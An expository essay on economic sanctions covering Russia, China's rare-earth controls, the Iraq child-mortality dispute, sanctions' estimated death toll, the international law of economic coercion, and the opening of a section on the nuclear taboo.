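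Trade sanctions had a similar weakness. Yalcin and colleagues estimated their effect with a gravity model, the standard tool, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the costs of trading between them. Their version controls for anything that changed a country's trade with all its partners in a given year, so it compares Russia's trade with sanctioning countries to its trade with the rest. By this measure, the sanctions of 2022 and 2023 reduced Russia's trade with the countries that imposed them by about 24 percent. American and Canadian sanctions had the largest effect, and British and Japanese sanctions had the smallest.

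Russia's trade with China, India and Turkey grew by more than ordinary rerouting would explain. Yalcin and colleagues infer that trading with Russia had become cheaper, and suggest that this may have made up for Russia's losses elsewhere or even left it better off. They do not establish this, and they advise caution about wartime trade data. The change in the oil trade is clearer. China and India's share of Russia's crude exports rose from 26 percent in 2021 to close to 75 percent in the first quarter of 2023.

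Russia did not withdraw from Ukraine. Felbermayr and colleagues recall that in 2022 almost all scholars agreed sanctions would hurt Russia without getting it to leave, and most supported them anyway, to raise the cost of the war and discourage others. The asset freeze therefore makes more sense as denial and punishment than as coercion. In 2024 the G7 countries also agreed to lend Ukraine $50 billion and to use the profits on the frozen assets to repay the loan.

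### China's minerals, 2010 to 2026

China first used its hold over rare earths in September 2010, after the Japanese coast guard detained the captain of a Chinese trawler near islands that both countries claim. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*, a 2026 briefing on American dependence, reports that Chinese customs stopped shipments to Japan, which at the time bought close to 90 percent of its rare earths from China. Beijing denied imposing an embargo. Japan released the captain within weeks, but the briefing also notes that prices rose about tenfold over the following year, and Japan spent the next decade paying for mines and refineries elsewhere.

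In April 2025, China responded to American tariffs by requiring licenses to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. The rules closed car plants in Europe. American car makers reported shortages within weeks, and aerospace companies had to ration some materials. In May, the United States retaliated by restricting sales of chip-design software to China. It lifted the restriction in early July, after Beijing agreed to approve more magnet exports. Until then, the United States had treated its technology controls as a national security matter, separate from trade bargaining.

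In October China went much further, raising the number of rare earths under licence to twelve and claiming authority over goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 percent of their value. The second measure was China's version of the foreign direct product rule that the United States had used against Huawei. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China suspended the October rules for a year. The United States lowered a tariff and, for the same period, suspended a new rule that would have extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

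The United States also reduced its support for Taiwan and loosened its controls on advanced technology after Busan, according to Opinión Global's *The Fault Lines in China's Power*. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments set up boards for trade and investment. The White House listed among its achievements a Chinese promise to address American concerns about shortages of rare earths and other minerals, most of which American companies had been able to buy without such a promise a year and a half earlier.

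China thus won concessions from a stronger opponent with which it had poor relations, an outcome that Hufbauer's table suggests is unlikely. It helped that China only wanted the United States to undo or postpone recent measures, a much smaller concession than Iran giving up its nuclear programme, and could offer immediate relief in return. China also gave up little revenue by restricting rare earths, which bring in little money. But Trump wanted a trade deal for other reasons too, and China was under heavy tariffs, so some of the apparent American surrender was ordinary bargaining.

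The truce postponed the use of these weapons without removing them. China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026, some weeks after Xi's planned September visit to Washington, but kept the right to reimpose them at will. The April licences stayed in force, along with what Sinica Podcast's *The China Chokepoints Nobody's Watching* describes as a surveillance system for foreign supply chains. The truce did not cover Japan. In early 2026 China stopped all exports of certain controlled materials to Japan after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that Japanese forces could intervene if China attacked Taiwan.

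How long this power lasts depends on how quickly other countries can refine their own minerals. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025), a report to the US Congress, warns of significant short-term costs from Chinese controls. The US government has bought about 15 percent of MP Materials, a mining company in California, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. Most such projects in the United States and allied countries will not reach full scale before about 2035. Japan began its own effort in 2010 and was still exposed to Chinese controls in 2026.

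### Child deaths in Iraq

The harm to civilians became a political issue because of Iraq. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with it apart from limited humanitarian supplies. *Banning the Worst Excesses of Economic Coercion* (Millar and Tilahun, 2026) calls this the most sweeping economic embargo in modern history. Iraq's economy contracted severely, and its water and sanitation systems decayed, although the bombing of 1991 had also damaged them. In 1995 the UN created a programme that let Iraq sell oil to pay for food and medicine, but it repaired only part of the harm.

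In 1999 UNICEF reported, based on a survey, that deaths among children under five in government-controlled Iraq had risen from 56 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. It calculated that half a million fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if child mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s. Critics of the embargo repeated the half-million figure for years.

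The 1999 survey finding that child mortality rose sharply under sanctions was almost certainly wrong. After Saddam Hussein's government fell in 2003, new surveys of Iraqi mothers covered births and deaths over the same period and found no large rise. Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli compared the surveys in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (2017) and concluded that the Iraqi government had manipulated the 1999 data. An earlier estimate of 567,000 child deaths, based on a 1995 survey in Baghdad, was discredited when one of the researchers went back to the families and could not confirm many of the deaths.

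The embargo still did harm. Families lost income, savings and schooling, and child mortality might have fallen faster without it. The Iraqi government's food rations may have prevented many deaths. But the most influential figure on the human toll of sanctions depended on data collected under a government that wanted the sanctions lifted, and similar problems arise wherever the target controls the statistics. By 2003 the UN had already decided, partly because of this figure, to replace general embargoes with measures aimed at particular people and goods.

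### When firms refuse lawful business

Targeted sanctions usually exempt food, medicine and humanitarian aid, but these goods can still fail to arrive because overcompliant firms often refuse to ship them, insure them or handle the payment.

Suppose a bank would earn $1,000 for handling a $200,000 payment for medicine. It first has to check the buyer, the buyer's owners, the hospital and every bank along the way, which can easily cost more than $1,000 in staff time. If it makes a mistake, it could face a penalty many thousands of times larger than its fee. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas paid $8.9 billion for processing payments on behalf of countries under American sanctions. That case didn't involve medicine, but a few such penalties can be enough to make a cautious bank close every account connected with Iran.

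Millar and Tilahun describe banks and shipping companies withdrawing entirely from sanctioned markets, while aid organisations wait for slow licensing offices. This can cause shortages that no government ordered. Iranian health care suffered badly under the sanctions before 2015, even though these exempted medicine. Overcompliance by banks and shipping companies can't have been the only cause, because a country that sells half as much oil also has less foreign currency to buy medicine with. When the UN sanctions on Iran returned on 28 September 2025, Al Jazeera's *Sanctions are not a humane alternative to war* warned that health care could suffer in the same way again.

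Governments benefit from overcompliance, so it is not simply an accident that better guidance would cure. A bank that avoids even legal business with a sanctioned country also avoids the transactions the sanctioning state most wants to stop, and the state spends nothing on enforcement. But overcompliance becomes a problem when the state wants to ease the pressure. In May 2016, four months after the United States had lifted many of its sanctions under the nuclear agreement, Secretary of State John Kerry met European bankers in London and told them that they were free to do legitimate business with Iran. The large banks mostly stayed away. HSBC's chief legal officer, Stuart Levey, who had earlier run the campaign against Iran at the US Treasury, publicly refused. The American government could not fully deliver the relief it had promised Iran, which made any later promise less credible.

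### A worldwide estimate

*Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, 2025), published in The Lancet Global Health, estimates that sanctions imposed by the United States or the European Union without a parallel UN programme caused 564,258 deaths a year worldwide between 2012 and 2021 (95 percent confidence interval 367,838 to 760,677). This would be 3.6 percent of all deaths in the sanctioned countries. According to the paper, battles killed about 106,000 people a year in the same period.

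The study covers 152 countries from 1971 to 2021. Its basic model can be written as

ln(mortality) = β × (sanctions in force) + controls + country effect + year effect.

The country effect removes lasting differences such as geography, and the year effect removes changes that reached every country, such as new vaccines. The controls include income, schooling, democracy and war. β is the remaining change in mortality associated with sanctions. For children under five and sanctions of all kinds, β is 0.084, which means that mortality is about 8.8 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. By this estimate, sanctions account for about 8,100 of every 100,000 deaths of young children in a sanctioned country. For people between 60 and 80, the increase in mortality is about 2.4 percent.

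Such a correlation could arise even if sanctions did no harm, because governments tend to impose them on countries that are already in trouble. A coup or a collapse into dictatorship may bring sanctions and also ruin hospitals. Rodríguez and colleagues addressed this in three ways. They gave more weight to unsanctioned countries that resembled the sanctioned ones. They checked whether mortality had started to rise before the sanctions, and found no significant sign of it. They also used votes in the UN General Assembly to estimate the effect of sanctions, reasoning that the United States and Europe are more likely to sanction countries that vote differently from them, and that the votes themselves do not affect health.

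These checks make the result more credible but not conclusive. If sanctions follow a coup within months, mortality before the sanctions will look normal whether the coup or the sanctions caused the later harm. Governments that vote against the West may also run their economies differently. The study adds controls for trade and macroeconomic policy, and its main result holds in most versions, but the controls cannot cover every difference. Felbermayr and colleagues also warn that models with country and year effects can give biased results when sanctions start and stop. Rodríguez and colleagues report alternative methods meant to address part of this problem.

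Some of the study's results are hard to interpret. Sanctions that restricted only such things as weapons, military aid or travel were also associated with significantly higher mortality in four of the seven age groups. A travel ban on generals should not cause infant deaths, so part of the association probably reflects the crises that lead to sanctions. But the study found no significant effect for UN sanctions. The UN often acts in countries at war, so if crises explained the whole association, its sanctions should also be associated with high mortality. However, the estimates for UN sanctions are too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect.

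The confidence interval does not cover these doubts either, because it measures only how much the estimate might vary by chance if the model is right. The safest conclusion is that broad economic sanctions probably raise mortality, by an amount that nobody knows well. This fits the evidence on income. Felbermayr and colleagues cite several studies in which sanctions reduced growth and increased poverty, and poorer countries generally have higher death rates. The Center for Economic and Policy Research, a Washington institute where Weisbrot works and which has long criticised American sanctions, funded the research behind the mortality estimate, and Rodríguez has been an expert witness in litigation involving Venezuela.

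### Sanctions and weapons of mass destruction

*Sanctions of Mass Destruction*, a 1999 Foreign Affairs article by the political scientists John Mueller and Karl Mueller, argued that economic sanctions might have contributed to more deaths since the Cold War than all weapons of mass destruction in history. Its evidence came mainly from Iraq.

The atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of 1945, and poison gas killed around 90,000 soldiers in the First World War. Iraq's chemical attacks in the 1980s and some smaller uses bring the total to perhaps 300,000 or 400,000. Japan's germ warfare in China could raise it substantially, but estimates of those deaths vary too widely to add confidently. Half a million dead Iraqi children would have exceeded the total. Without the 1999 survey, the Muellers lose their main piece of evidence, and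 no reliable count of deaths from the Iraq embargo has replaced it.

The Lancet Global Health estimate of 564,000 deaths a year would easily support their claim, since it implies that sanctions killed about 5.6 million people between 2012 and 2021. Even if the study exaggerated the effect tenfold, the total would still be 560,000. The claim is therefore plausible, but it depends on a statistical association whose cause is still disputed, unlike the cause of the deaths at Hiroshima.

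The comparison also covers only past deaths. Nuclear weapons account for so few of them partly because no state has used one in war since August 1945.

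## Which rules limit economic coercion?

International law restricts economic pressure more tightly in war than in peace. Deliberately starving a besieged city is a war crime, but a government that stops all trade with another country in peacetime usually breaks no rule, unless it has signed a treaty promising to trade. In *"Humanizing" Economic Sanctions?*, Tilahun and Okafor conclude that warfare "appears more rigorously regulated than economic sanctions" when it comes to protecting civilians.

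### Neutral trade before 1914

In the nineteenth century, the main legal limits on economic warfare protected neutral merchants. After the Crimean War, the European powers signed the 1856 Declaration of Paris, which abolished privateering, the licensing of private ships to raid enemy shipping. The declaration also protected enemy goods on neutral ships and neutral goods on enemy ships from capture, except for contraband, meaning supplies for war. Neutrals had to respect a blockade only if enough warships were present to enforce it.

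The declaration did not define contraband. In 1909 the naval powers agreed on lists of contraband in the Declaration of London. Under its rules, a navy could always seize arms, but it could seize food and fuel only if they were bound for the enemy's government or armed forces, and it could never seize raw cotton, rubber or metal ores. The agreement never came into force because the House of Lords rejected the bill Britain needed to ratify it.

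When war broke out in 1914, Britain promised to follow the Declaration of London with some changes, then kept changing it until little of it remained. In March 1915, in response to Germany's submarine campaign, it announced that it would stop all goods going to or from Germany, even on neutral ships and through neutral ports. It rationed what Germany's neutral neighbours could import so that they would have nothing to resell to Germany. In 1916 it published a blacklist of firms in neutral countries, including dozens in the United States, and barred British subjects from trading with them.

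German submarines were meanwhile sinking neutral ships without warning. Each side justified its measures as reprisals for the other's, which the law allowed, so the rules broke down even though no one renounced them in principle. They also lost their strongest defender in 1917, when the United States, the largest neutral trading power, entered the war and joined the blockade it had protested against.

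### The League's economic weapon

After the First World War, many people on the winning side believed the blockade had done much to defeat Germany, and some hoped the threat of another would prevent the next war. Article 16 of the Covenant of the League of Nations, which came into force in 1920, obliged members to cut off all trade and finance with any member that went to war in breach of its promises. They also had to stop the offender's dealings with countries outside the League, as secondary sanctions do today. President Woodrow Wilson called this a "peaceful, silent, deadly remedy" that would make force unnecessary.

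In *The Economic Weapon* (2022), the historian Nicholas Mulder compares the hope behind the League of Nations' sanctions to nuclear deterrence. The people who designed the sanctions had seen hunger and disease in Central Europe and expected every government to remember them. They hoped that a blockade would be so terrifying that nobody would have to impose one. Mulder also argues that the League changed the law by making the complete isolation of a country, previously a wartime measure, available to states that were formally at peace.

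The threat of League of Nations sanctions seems to have worked on small countries. Yugoslavia withdrew its troops from Albania in 1921, and Greece withdrew from Bulgaria in 1925, after the League's leading members raised the possibility. The threat did not work on Italy, which invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. About fifty states restricted trade with Italy but did not embargo oil, and Italy completed its conquest by May 1936. Mulder argues that fear of blockade made a larger war more likely. Germany and Japan tried to protect themselves, first by becoming self-sufficient and then by seizing territory that had the oil, food and metals they lacked.

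Some contemporaries objected to a peace that depended on threatening civilians with hunger. In 1921 the League's Assembly advised members to treat cutting off a population's food as "an extremely drastic measure", for use only if other measures were clearly inadequate. This early attempt to put a humanitarian limit on peacetime sanctions was only guidance. It was also in tension with the theory behind Article 16, because a threat meant to work by terror is weaker when those making it promise restraint.

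### What the UN Charter left out

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the "threat or use of force" between states but does not mention economic pressure. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, Brazil proposed adding economic measures to the ban, and the committee responsible rejected the amendment by 26 votes to 2. *Reconciling the Global North-South Divide on the Use of Force* (Batinga, 2024) describes this vote as one of the main reasons most lawyers think "force" means armed force. The vote alone does not prove that reading, because some delegates may have thought the addition unnecessary. But Article 41 also supports it, by listing the interruption of economic relations among the measures "not involving the use of armed force" that the Security Council can order.

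Poorer countries repeatedly raised the question of whether the ban on force should cover economic coercion. In 1952 a Bolivian delegate told a UN committee that a state commits aggression if it deprives another of the resources it earns from fair trade. Dahomey, now Benin, later argued that industrialized countries could endanger a developing country's political independence by endangering its economy. This argument is strong because, if the ban on force exists to protect independence, it is odd for it to cover a small border raid but not the ruin of a country's main export.

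The Vienna conference of 1968 and 1969, which wrote the modern law of treaties, debated whether economic coercion should make a treaty invalid. Delegates accepted that a treaty is void if one side obtained it by an unlawful threat of force. Nineteen countries, most of them developing, proposed that force should include economic and political pressure. Western governments replied that this would make treaties insecure, since poor countries almost always feel some economic pressure when they negotiate with rich ones. Several implied that they might reject the whole convention, and the sponsors did not insist on a vote. The conference left the binding text unchanged and adopted a separate declaration condemning economic coercion in the making of treaties.

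In 1970 the General Assembly adopted the Friendly Relations Declaration without a vote. It states that no country may use "economic, political or any other type of measures to coerce another State" into giving up the free exercise of its sovereign rights. The drafters placed this sentence, which resembles the ban that developing countries had wanted, under the duty not to intervene in other states' affairs rather than in the part on force. Batinga notes that a leading commentary on the Charter takes the placement as further evidence that Article 2(4) concerns only armed force.

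Much of the language in the 1970 declaration came from Latin America. The 1948 charter of the Organization of American States, which the United States ratified, already forbade economic measures meant to force the will of another state. In *Intervention's Idiosyncrasies* (2019), Stephen Townley, a former legal adviser at the American mission to the UN, suggests that the declaration is so strict because of this Latin American tradition and because the argument about the meaning of force carried over into the drafting of the rule on intervention. The British had told the drafting committee in 1964 that even trying to define intervention would be "unwise and unprofitable". The finished declaration contains a sweeping prohibition but does not define coercion.

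### Nicaragua against the United States

The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, had to apply the rule in 1986. Nicaragua had sued the United States mainly for mining Nicaraguan harbours and supporting the armed rebels known as the contras, but also complained of economic pressure. The United States had ended its economic aid in 1981, cut the quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90 percent in 1983 and banned almost all trade with Nicaragua in May 1985. Nicaragua argued that these measures amounted to indirect intervention.

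In the court's definition, a state intervenes unlawfully when it uses coercion over matters that another state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political system, its economic system or its foreign policy. The American measures appeared to fit, because the Reagan administration openly wanted Nicaragua to change both its alliances and the way it was governed. The court nevertheless decided that "such action on the economic plane" did not violate the customary rule against intervention. (Customary law consists of rules that states generally follow and believe to be binding, even without a treaty.)

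The judges hardly explained this conclusion. Hofer (2017), in *The Developed/Developing Divide on Unilateral Coercive Measures*, notes that "such action" could mean these particular measures or embargoes in general, and that the court never said how much economic pressure would be too much. The judgment therefore leaves open the possibility that an embargo could be intervention. But it makes such a claim very hard to win, since Nicaragua's failed even though it was a poor country that had lost its aid, most of its sugar quota and then its trade with a much larger neighbour.

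Nicaragua had more success invoking its 1956 treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation with the United States. The court reasoned that a state does not have to keep trading with another unless a treaty or some other specific obligation requires it. The judges then considered how far each measure undermined the treaty.

| American measure | Breach of the customary rule against intervention? | Breach of the 1956 treaty? |
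|---|---|---|
| End of economic aid, 1981 | No | No, because giving aid is voluntary |
| 90 percent cut in the sugar quota, 1983 | No | No, because it did not defeat the treaty's purpose |
| Trade embargo, 1985 | No | Yes |

The treaty made an exception for measures necessary to protect a country's essential security interests. The court held that judges could decide whether a measure was necessary, and that the embargo was unnecessary. But the United States had given a year's notice to end the treaty at the same time as it announced the embargo, and the treaty expired eight weeks before the judgment.

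Iran had a similar experience after the United States reimposed sanctions in 2018. It sued under a 1955 treaty of amity, and that October the court ordered the United States to let through medicine, food and parts for the safety of civil aircraft while the case continued. The United States announced the same day that it was ending the treaty. Such a treaty can make a coercing state answer in court for what it did while the treaty was in force, but it does little to restrain a state that is willing to withdraw.

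### Retorsion, countermeasures and the security exception

Lawyers classify a sanction by whether it breaks an existing legal obligation. A retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaks none, such as ending voluntary aid or imposing an embargo where no treaty protects trade. A countermeasure would normally be illegal, but the law excuses it because the target acted illegally first.

Suppose countries A and B have a treaty that lets each country's airlines land in the other, but no agreement about wine. If A stops buying B's wine, that is retorsion, and B has no legal complaint. If A bans B's aircraft, it breaks the treaty. A can defend the ban as a countermeasure if B has illegally seized the property of A's citizens and refuses to compensate them, but not if A merely dislikes B's foreign policy.

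In 2001, the UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions for countermeasures. A state may take them only to make the target comply with its obligations, not to punish it. Countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury, must stop once the target complies, and may not violate fundamental human rights. On the usual view, a retorsion does not have to meet any of these conditions.

The freeze on Russia's central bank reserves is a hard case. States normally give one another's central banks legal immunity, and many lawyers therefore think the freeze needs a legal justification. Russia's invasion was plainly illegal, but its direct victim was Ukraine, and lawyers dispute whether other countries may take countermeasures on a victim's behalf. The International Law Commission left this question open. Allowing such countermeasures would let states punish aggression against a country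 too weak to respond alone, but it would also give powerful states more chances to appoint themselves as enforcers. Confiscating the money would be harder to justify than freezing it, because a countermeasure should be reversible.

Tilahun and Okafor criticize the law of countermeasures for a different reason. Its drafters had in mind a dispute between two governments, each able to look after itself. Unlike the law of war, which separates soldiers from civilians, the law of countermeasures does not separate the people a sanction is allowed to hurt from those it is not. A government can therefore reclassify bystanders as targets.

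Trade agreements create many more obligations that could restrict coercion, but the World Trade Organization's (WTO) main agreement on goods includes a security exception. WTO members promise not to discriminate against one another and, in most cases, not to ban imports or exports. However, Article XXI of the agreement lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary" for its essential security in time of war or "other emergency in international relations". The United States has long maintained that no outsider can review a government's decision to use this exception.

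WTO panels have reviewed governments' claims that security justifies their trade restrictions. In 2019 a panel decided that it could check whether an emergency existed and whether the measure was plausibly connected to it. It then ruled in favour of Russia, which had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory. Another panel applied a similar test in 2020 to Saudi Arabia, which had joined several neighbours in isolating Qatar. The panel accepted that keeping Saudi lawyers from representing a Qatari company could be a security measure, but not that security explained Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster that was harming the same company.

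In 2022 a WTO panel ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed to the WTO's appeals body, which had been unable to hear cases since 2019 because Washington had blocked new appointments, so the ruling never became binding. Even a working appeals body would probably stop little coercion with the plausibility test, because states tend to coerce one another during crises, when an emergency is easiest to show.

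### What counts as coercion?

Where no treaty applies, the legality of a sanction depends on the meaning of "coercion", which neither the 1970 Friendly Relations Declaration nor the International Court of Justice's 1986 Nicaragua judgment defined. Milanovic (2023), in *Revisiting Coercion as an Element of Prohibited Intervention in International Law*, thinks that lawyers disagree about the term partly because they confuse two ideas. One is extortion, in which a state threatens or inflicts harm to make another state meet a demand. The other is control, in which a state deprives another of the ability to make a choice, for instance by sabotaging the computers used in an election, and the victim may not know it has happened.

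The isolation of Qatar in 2017 looks like extortion. Saudi Arabia and its allies closed their airspace and disrupted trade, then presented thirteen demands, which included closing the television network Al Jazeera and cutting ties with Iran. Decisions about a country's media and foreign relations clearly belong to its own government. The American controls on selling advanced chips to China, by contrast, set no conditions for their removal. They could count as coercion only under the idea of control, and only if losing the chips takes a decision away from China. If the loss just makes China's plans slower and more expensive, the controls aren't coercion under either idea.

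Extortion is the more natural description of most sanctions. Sanctioning governments generally assume that if a state is free to stop trading for no reason at all, it can't break the law by offering to continue in exchange for a change of policy. But many countries' criminal law treats blackmail in the opposite way. A person may be free to publish an embarrassing photograph and still commit a crime by demanding money not to publish it.

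Coercion is also a matter of degree. In its work on state responsibility, the International Law Commission described coercion as conduct that leaves a state "no effective choice but to comply". Very few sanctions would meet that standard. Iran rejected the main American demands after 2018 despite severe economic damage, so by this definition it had not been coerced. A lower threshold would cover much ordinary diplomacy, including many trade negotiations.

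Developing countries have mostly wanted a broad definition. They argue that a people's right to choose its own political and economic system means little if a richer country can make the choice unaffordable. States that impose sanctions reply that they may choose their own trading partners, and that they use sanctions to defend international law. In submissions to a UN expert, the European Union said its sanctions served peace, democracy and human rights and were not punitive. Britain and the United States have argued in legal proceedings and negotiations that "intervention" is too vague to apply as a strict rule.

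Townley largely agrees that the prohibition is vague, and proposes treating it as a standard. In an old example he borrows from domestic law, a rule requires every driver to stop and look at a railway crossing, while a standard requires drivers to behave reasonably there. A standard would let a court consider a sanction's purpose, severity and context together. But few sanctions reach a court, so in practice the government imposing them would judge whether it was being reasonable.

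There is much more agreement about secondary sanctions. Most states, including many that impose sanctions, object when a government regulates foreigners' business with one another outside its territory. Since 1996, EU law has forbidden European companies to comply with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. The objection concerns jurisdiction, meaning a state's authority to make rules for particular people and places. A European government can therefore condemn the American penalties on its companies and still want to pressure Iran.

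Batinga builds a more ambitious argument on this. Many lawyers now accept that a cyberattack on a power grid can be a use of force if its scale and effects resemble those of a bombing. If effects matter more than the weapon, Batinga argues, sanctions that are both comprehensive and secondary might sometimes violate Article 2(4) too. The target would still have no right to respond with force, because only the gravest uses of force, called armed attacks, create that right. The argument is logical, but little state practice supports it. Governments adopted the effects test for cyberattacks, and hardly any of the major sanctioning powers have suggested applying it to their own sanctions.

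### Votes in the General Assembly

The best evidence for a general rule against economic coercion is the voting record of the UN General Assembly. Its resolutions are not binding, but they can show what states believe the law is. Every two years the Assembly adopts a resolution against using economic measures to coerce developing countries. The most recent vote, in December 2025, was 127 to 14 with 38 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*. In June 2025 the Assembly made 4 December an annual International Day against Unilateral Coercive Measures, by 116 votes to 51 with 6 abstentions.

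In 2015 a UN expert asked whether these majorities were a sign of an emerging rule. Hofer thinks they are not, because the resolutions are vaguely worded and the countries that impose most sanctions consistently object. The 2025 resolution, for instance, calls for an end to economic measures that the UN has not authorized or that are inconsistent with international law. A government that considers its sanctions lawful can say that the second category does not cover them. Milanovic also doubts that customary law can forbid something that so many states do regularly and openly defend as legal, though he finds it hard to reconcile this with any principled idea of coercion.

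The critics' own conduct also weakens their case. On 1 October 2026, China's ambassador, speaking for 28 countries including Russia and Iran, demanded that "a few Western countries" immediately lift all their unilateral coercive measures. The statement, summarized in Xinhua's *28 countries call for end to unilateral coercive measures at UN* (2026), added tariffs to the list of coercive tools. That same year, China cut off exports of controlled materials to Japan over a remark about Taiwan. Tilahun and Okafor observe that several emerging powers that used to oppose economic coercion now practise it.

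The Assembly has also voted almost every year since 1992 on the American embargo against Cuba, and opposition to the embargo used to be nearly unanimous.

| Year | In favour of ending the embargo | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 59 | 3 | 71 |
| 2015 and 2017 | 191 | 2 | 0 |
| 2024 | 187 | 2 | 1 |
| 2025 | 165 | 7 | 12 |
| 2026 | 130 | 17 | 25 |

Support for the UN resolution against the US embargo on Cuba fell to a 30-year low in the vote of 28 October 2026, according to Euronews' *Support for UN vote to end US embargo on Cuba falls* (2026). *Resolution Against U.S. Embargo on Cuba Faces Waning Support at UN* (Gomez, 2026) lists Argentina, Austria and Barbados among the countries that voted with the United States.

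The debate was largely about which baseline to use in judging the embargo's effect. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said "There is no blockade" and pointed to what Cuba could still buy, citing more than $876 million of American exports to the country in the first eight months of the year. The Cuban foreign minister, Bruno Rodríguez Parrilla, displayed a running counter of the embargo's cost, measured against what Cuba might have earned without it. The counter had reached $22.9 million since the debate opened the day before.

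Global Issues' *Backing for UN call to end Cuba embargo falls to 20-year low* (2026) also describes a severe energy crisis in Cuba that an American fuel embargo had worsened. The resolution lost 35 supporters in a year when the pressure on Cuba increased. If states had been voting mainly on their view of the law, so many would have had little reason to change their votes. The votes seem to depend at least as much on relations with Washington, so even the old majorities of 191 are weaker evidence of a legal rule than they appeared.

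### Starvation, targeting and humanitarian exemptions

States have accepted some narrower limits, and the firmest is the ban on starving civilians in war, which is fairly recent. The Union army's Lieber Code of 1863 allowed commanders to starve the enemy, "armed or unarmed". As late as 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg declined to convict a German field marshal for his part in the siege of Leningrad, where hunger had killed hundreds of thousands of people, although the judges wrote that they might wish the law were different.

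In 1977 an additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibited starving civilians as a method of warfare. The 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court made this a war crime in conflicts between states, and a 2019 amendment extended the crime to civil wars for countries that accept the amendment. In November 2024 the court issued its first arrest warrants on this charge, against Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over the war in Gaza. Israel rejects the accusation.

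The ban on starvation covers blockades and sieges, but only if they occur in an armed conflict and a commander uses hunger deliberately. In 1995 the International Committee of the Red Cross stated that the law of war also applies to sanctions imposed "in the context of" a conflict. One of its former legal advisers took this to include sanctions by parties outside the conflict, a reading that would cover Western measures against Russia. Outside a war, a government that causes a famine through sanctions might violate human rights law, but the starvation ban would not apply.

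Some scholars want to apply the rules of war to peacetime sanctions, but Tilahun and Okafor describe difficulties that others have found. Amichai Cohen pointed out that if sanctions could not target civilians, all but the most narrowly aimed would be illegal. Mary Ellen O'Connell worried instead that the rules would allow too much harm. The law of war permits a good deal of incidental harm to civilians because both sides are fighting, and governments might claim the same permission for peacetime sanctions.

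The embargo on Iraq led the Security Council to change how it designs sanctions. Between 1998 and 2003 the Swiss, German and Swedish governments sponsored expert meetings on how to freeze the assets of particular people, ban their travel and restrict particular goods. The Council has not imposed a new general trade embargo on a country since 1994. This limit is a settled practice, though no treaty requires it, and the Council can still come close to a general embargo by banning individual products. In 2017 it banned North Korea's exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles one after another, and together with earlier bans these covered most of what the country sold abroad.

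Targeted sanctions also allowed the people they named to challenge them in court. The EU had frozen the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because the UN listed him as a supporter of al-Qaeda. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the freeze because nobody had shown him the evidence or let him answer it. The following year, the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from that list. But a narrowly targeted sanction can still affect a whole population if its target is a hub, such as a central bank or national oil company. Ordinary Iranians or Venezuelans who lose work or medical care because of such a sanction have no comparable remedy, since they are not on any list themselves.

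The latest of these limits is a standing exemption for humanitarian aid from all the UN's asset freezes. The Security Council created it in December 2022 through Resolution 2664, which the United States and Ireland drafted and which passed by 14 votes to none, with India abstaining. Before then, humanitarian exemptions varied from one sanctions programme to another, and many required aid groups to apply for permission case by case. The UN, the Red Cross and many other aid organisations, along with the banks and suppliers they depend on, may now provide money, goods and services for humanitarian assistance and other basic human needs. For the sanctions on al-Qaeda and Islamic State, the Council first approved the exemption for two years, because some members feared that armed groups would divert aid. It removed the time limit in 2024.

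The resolution does not apply to sanctions that states impose on their own, which now do most of the economic damage. The US Treasury issued matching licences for many American programmes within two weeks, and the EU added similar exemptions to many of its own sanctions in 2023. Both acted voluntarily and could reverse the change. The exemptions also protect aid work better than ordinary commerce, although most countries get most of their food and medicine through trade. They permit banks to handle payments but do not require them to, so banks can continue to overcomply.

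## What is the nuclear taboo, and how strong is it?

The nuclear taboo is a widely shared belief that no country should be the first to use nuclear weapons, however small the weapon or good the reason. The best-known account of it is by the political scientist Nina Tannenwald. *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald 1999) distinguishes the belief from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, which is that no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Governments could have had many reasons for this. Tannenwald argues that one was a sense that using the weapons would be wrong, or that others would think so, and that without it some government would probably have used one during the Cold War. She does not claim that the taboo explains most of the record of non-use.

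### The American record

Tannenwald tested the claim on American decisions in wars where the enemy had no nuclear weapons of its own to retaliate with. If officials cared only about practical consequences, they should have written in their papers about targets, stockpiles and the risk of a wider war. If a taboo influenced them, they should also have written about the political damage from other people's disapproval, or about their conviction that their country does not do such things.

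The papers from the Korean War contain both kinds of argument. In 1950 the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the atomic stockpile was too small to use in Asia, saw few useful targets, and feared that an indecisive strike would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. But a State Department official warned that the world saw the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning" and would react to it very differently than to conventional bombing with the same results. When President Truman let slip that the bomb was under consideration, the British prime minister flew to Washington in alarm.

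In 1953, President Eisenhower saw atomic weapons as a cheap way to end the Korean War. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told the National Security Council that March that world opinion made the bomb unusable for the moment and that the government should work to change this. The meeting was secret, so Dulles was not trying to impress a foreign audience. In May the council nevertheless approved a plan for atomic attacks on China if peace talks failed. China agreed to terms a few weeks later, so nobody can know whether the taboo would otherwise have held.

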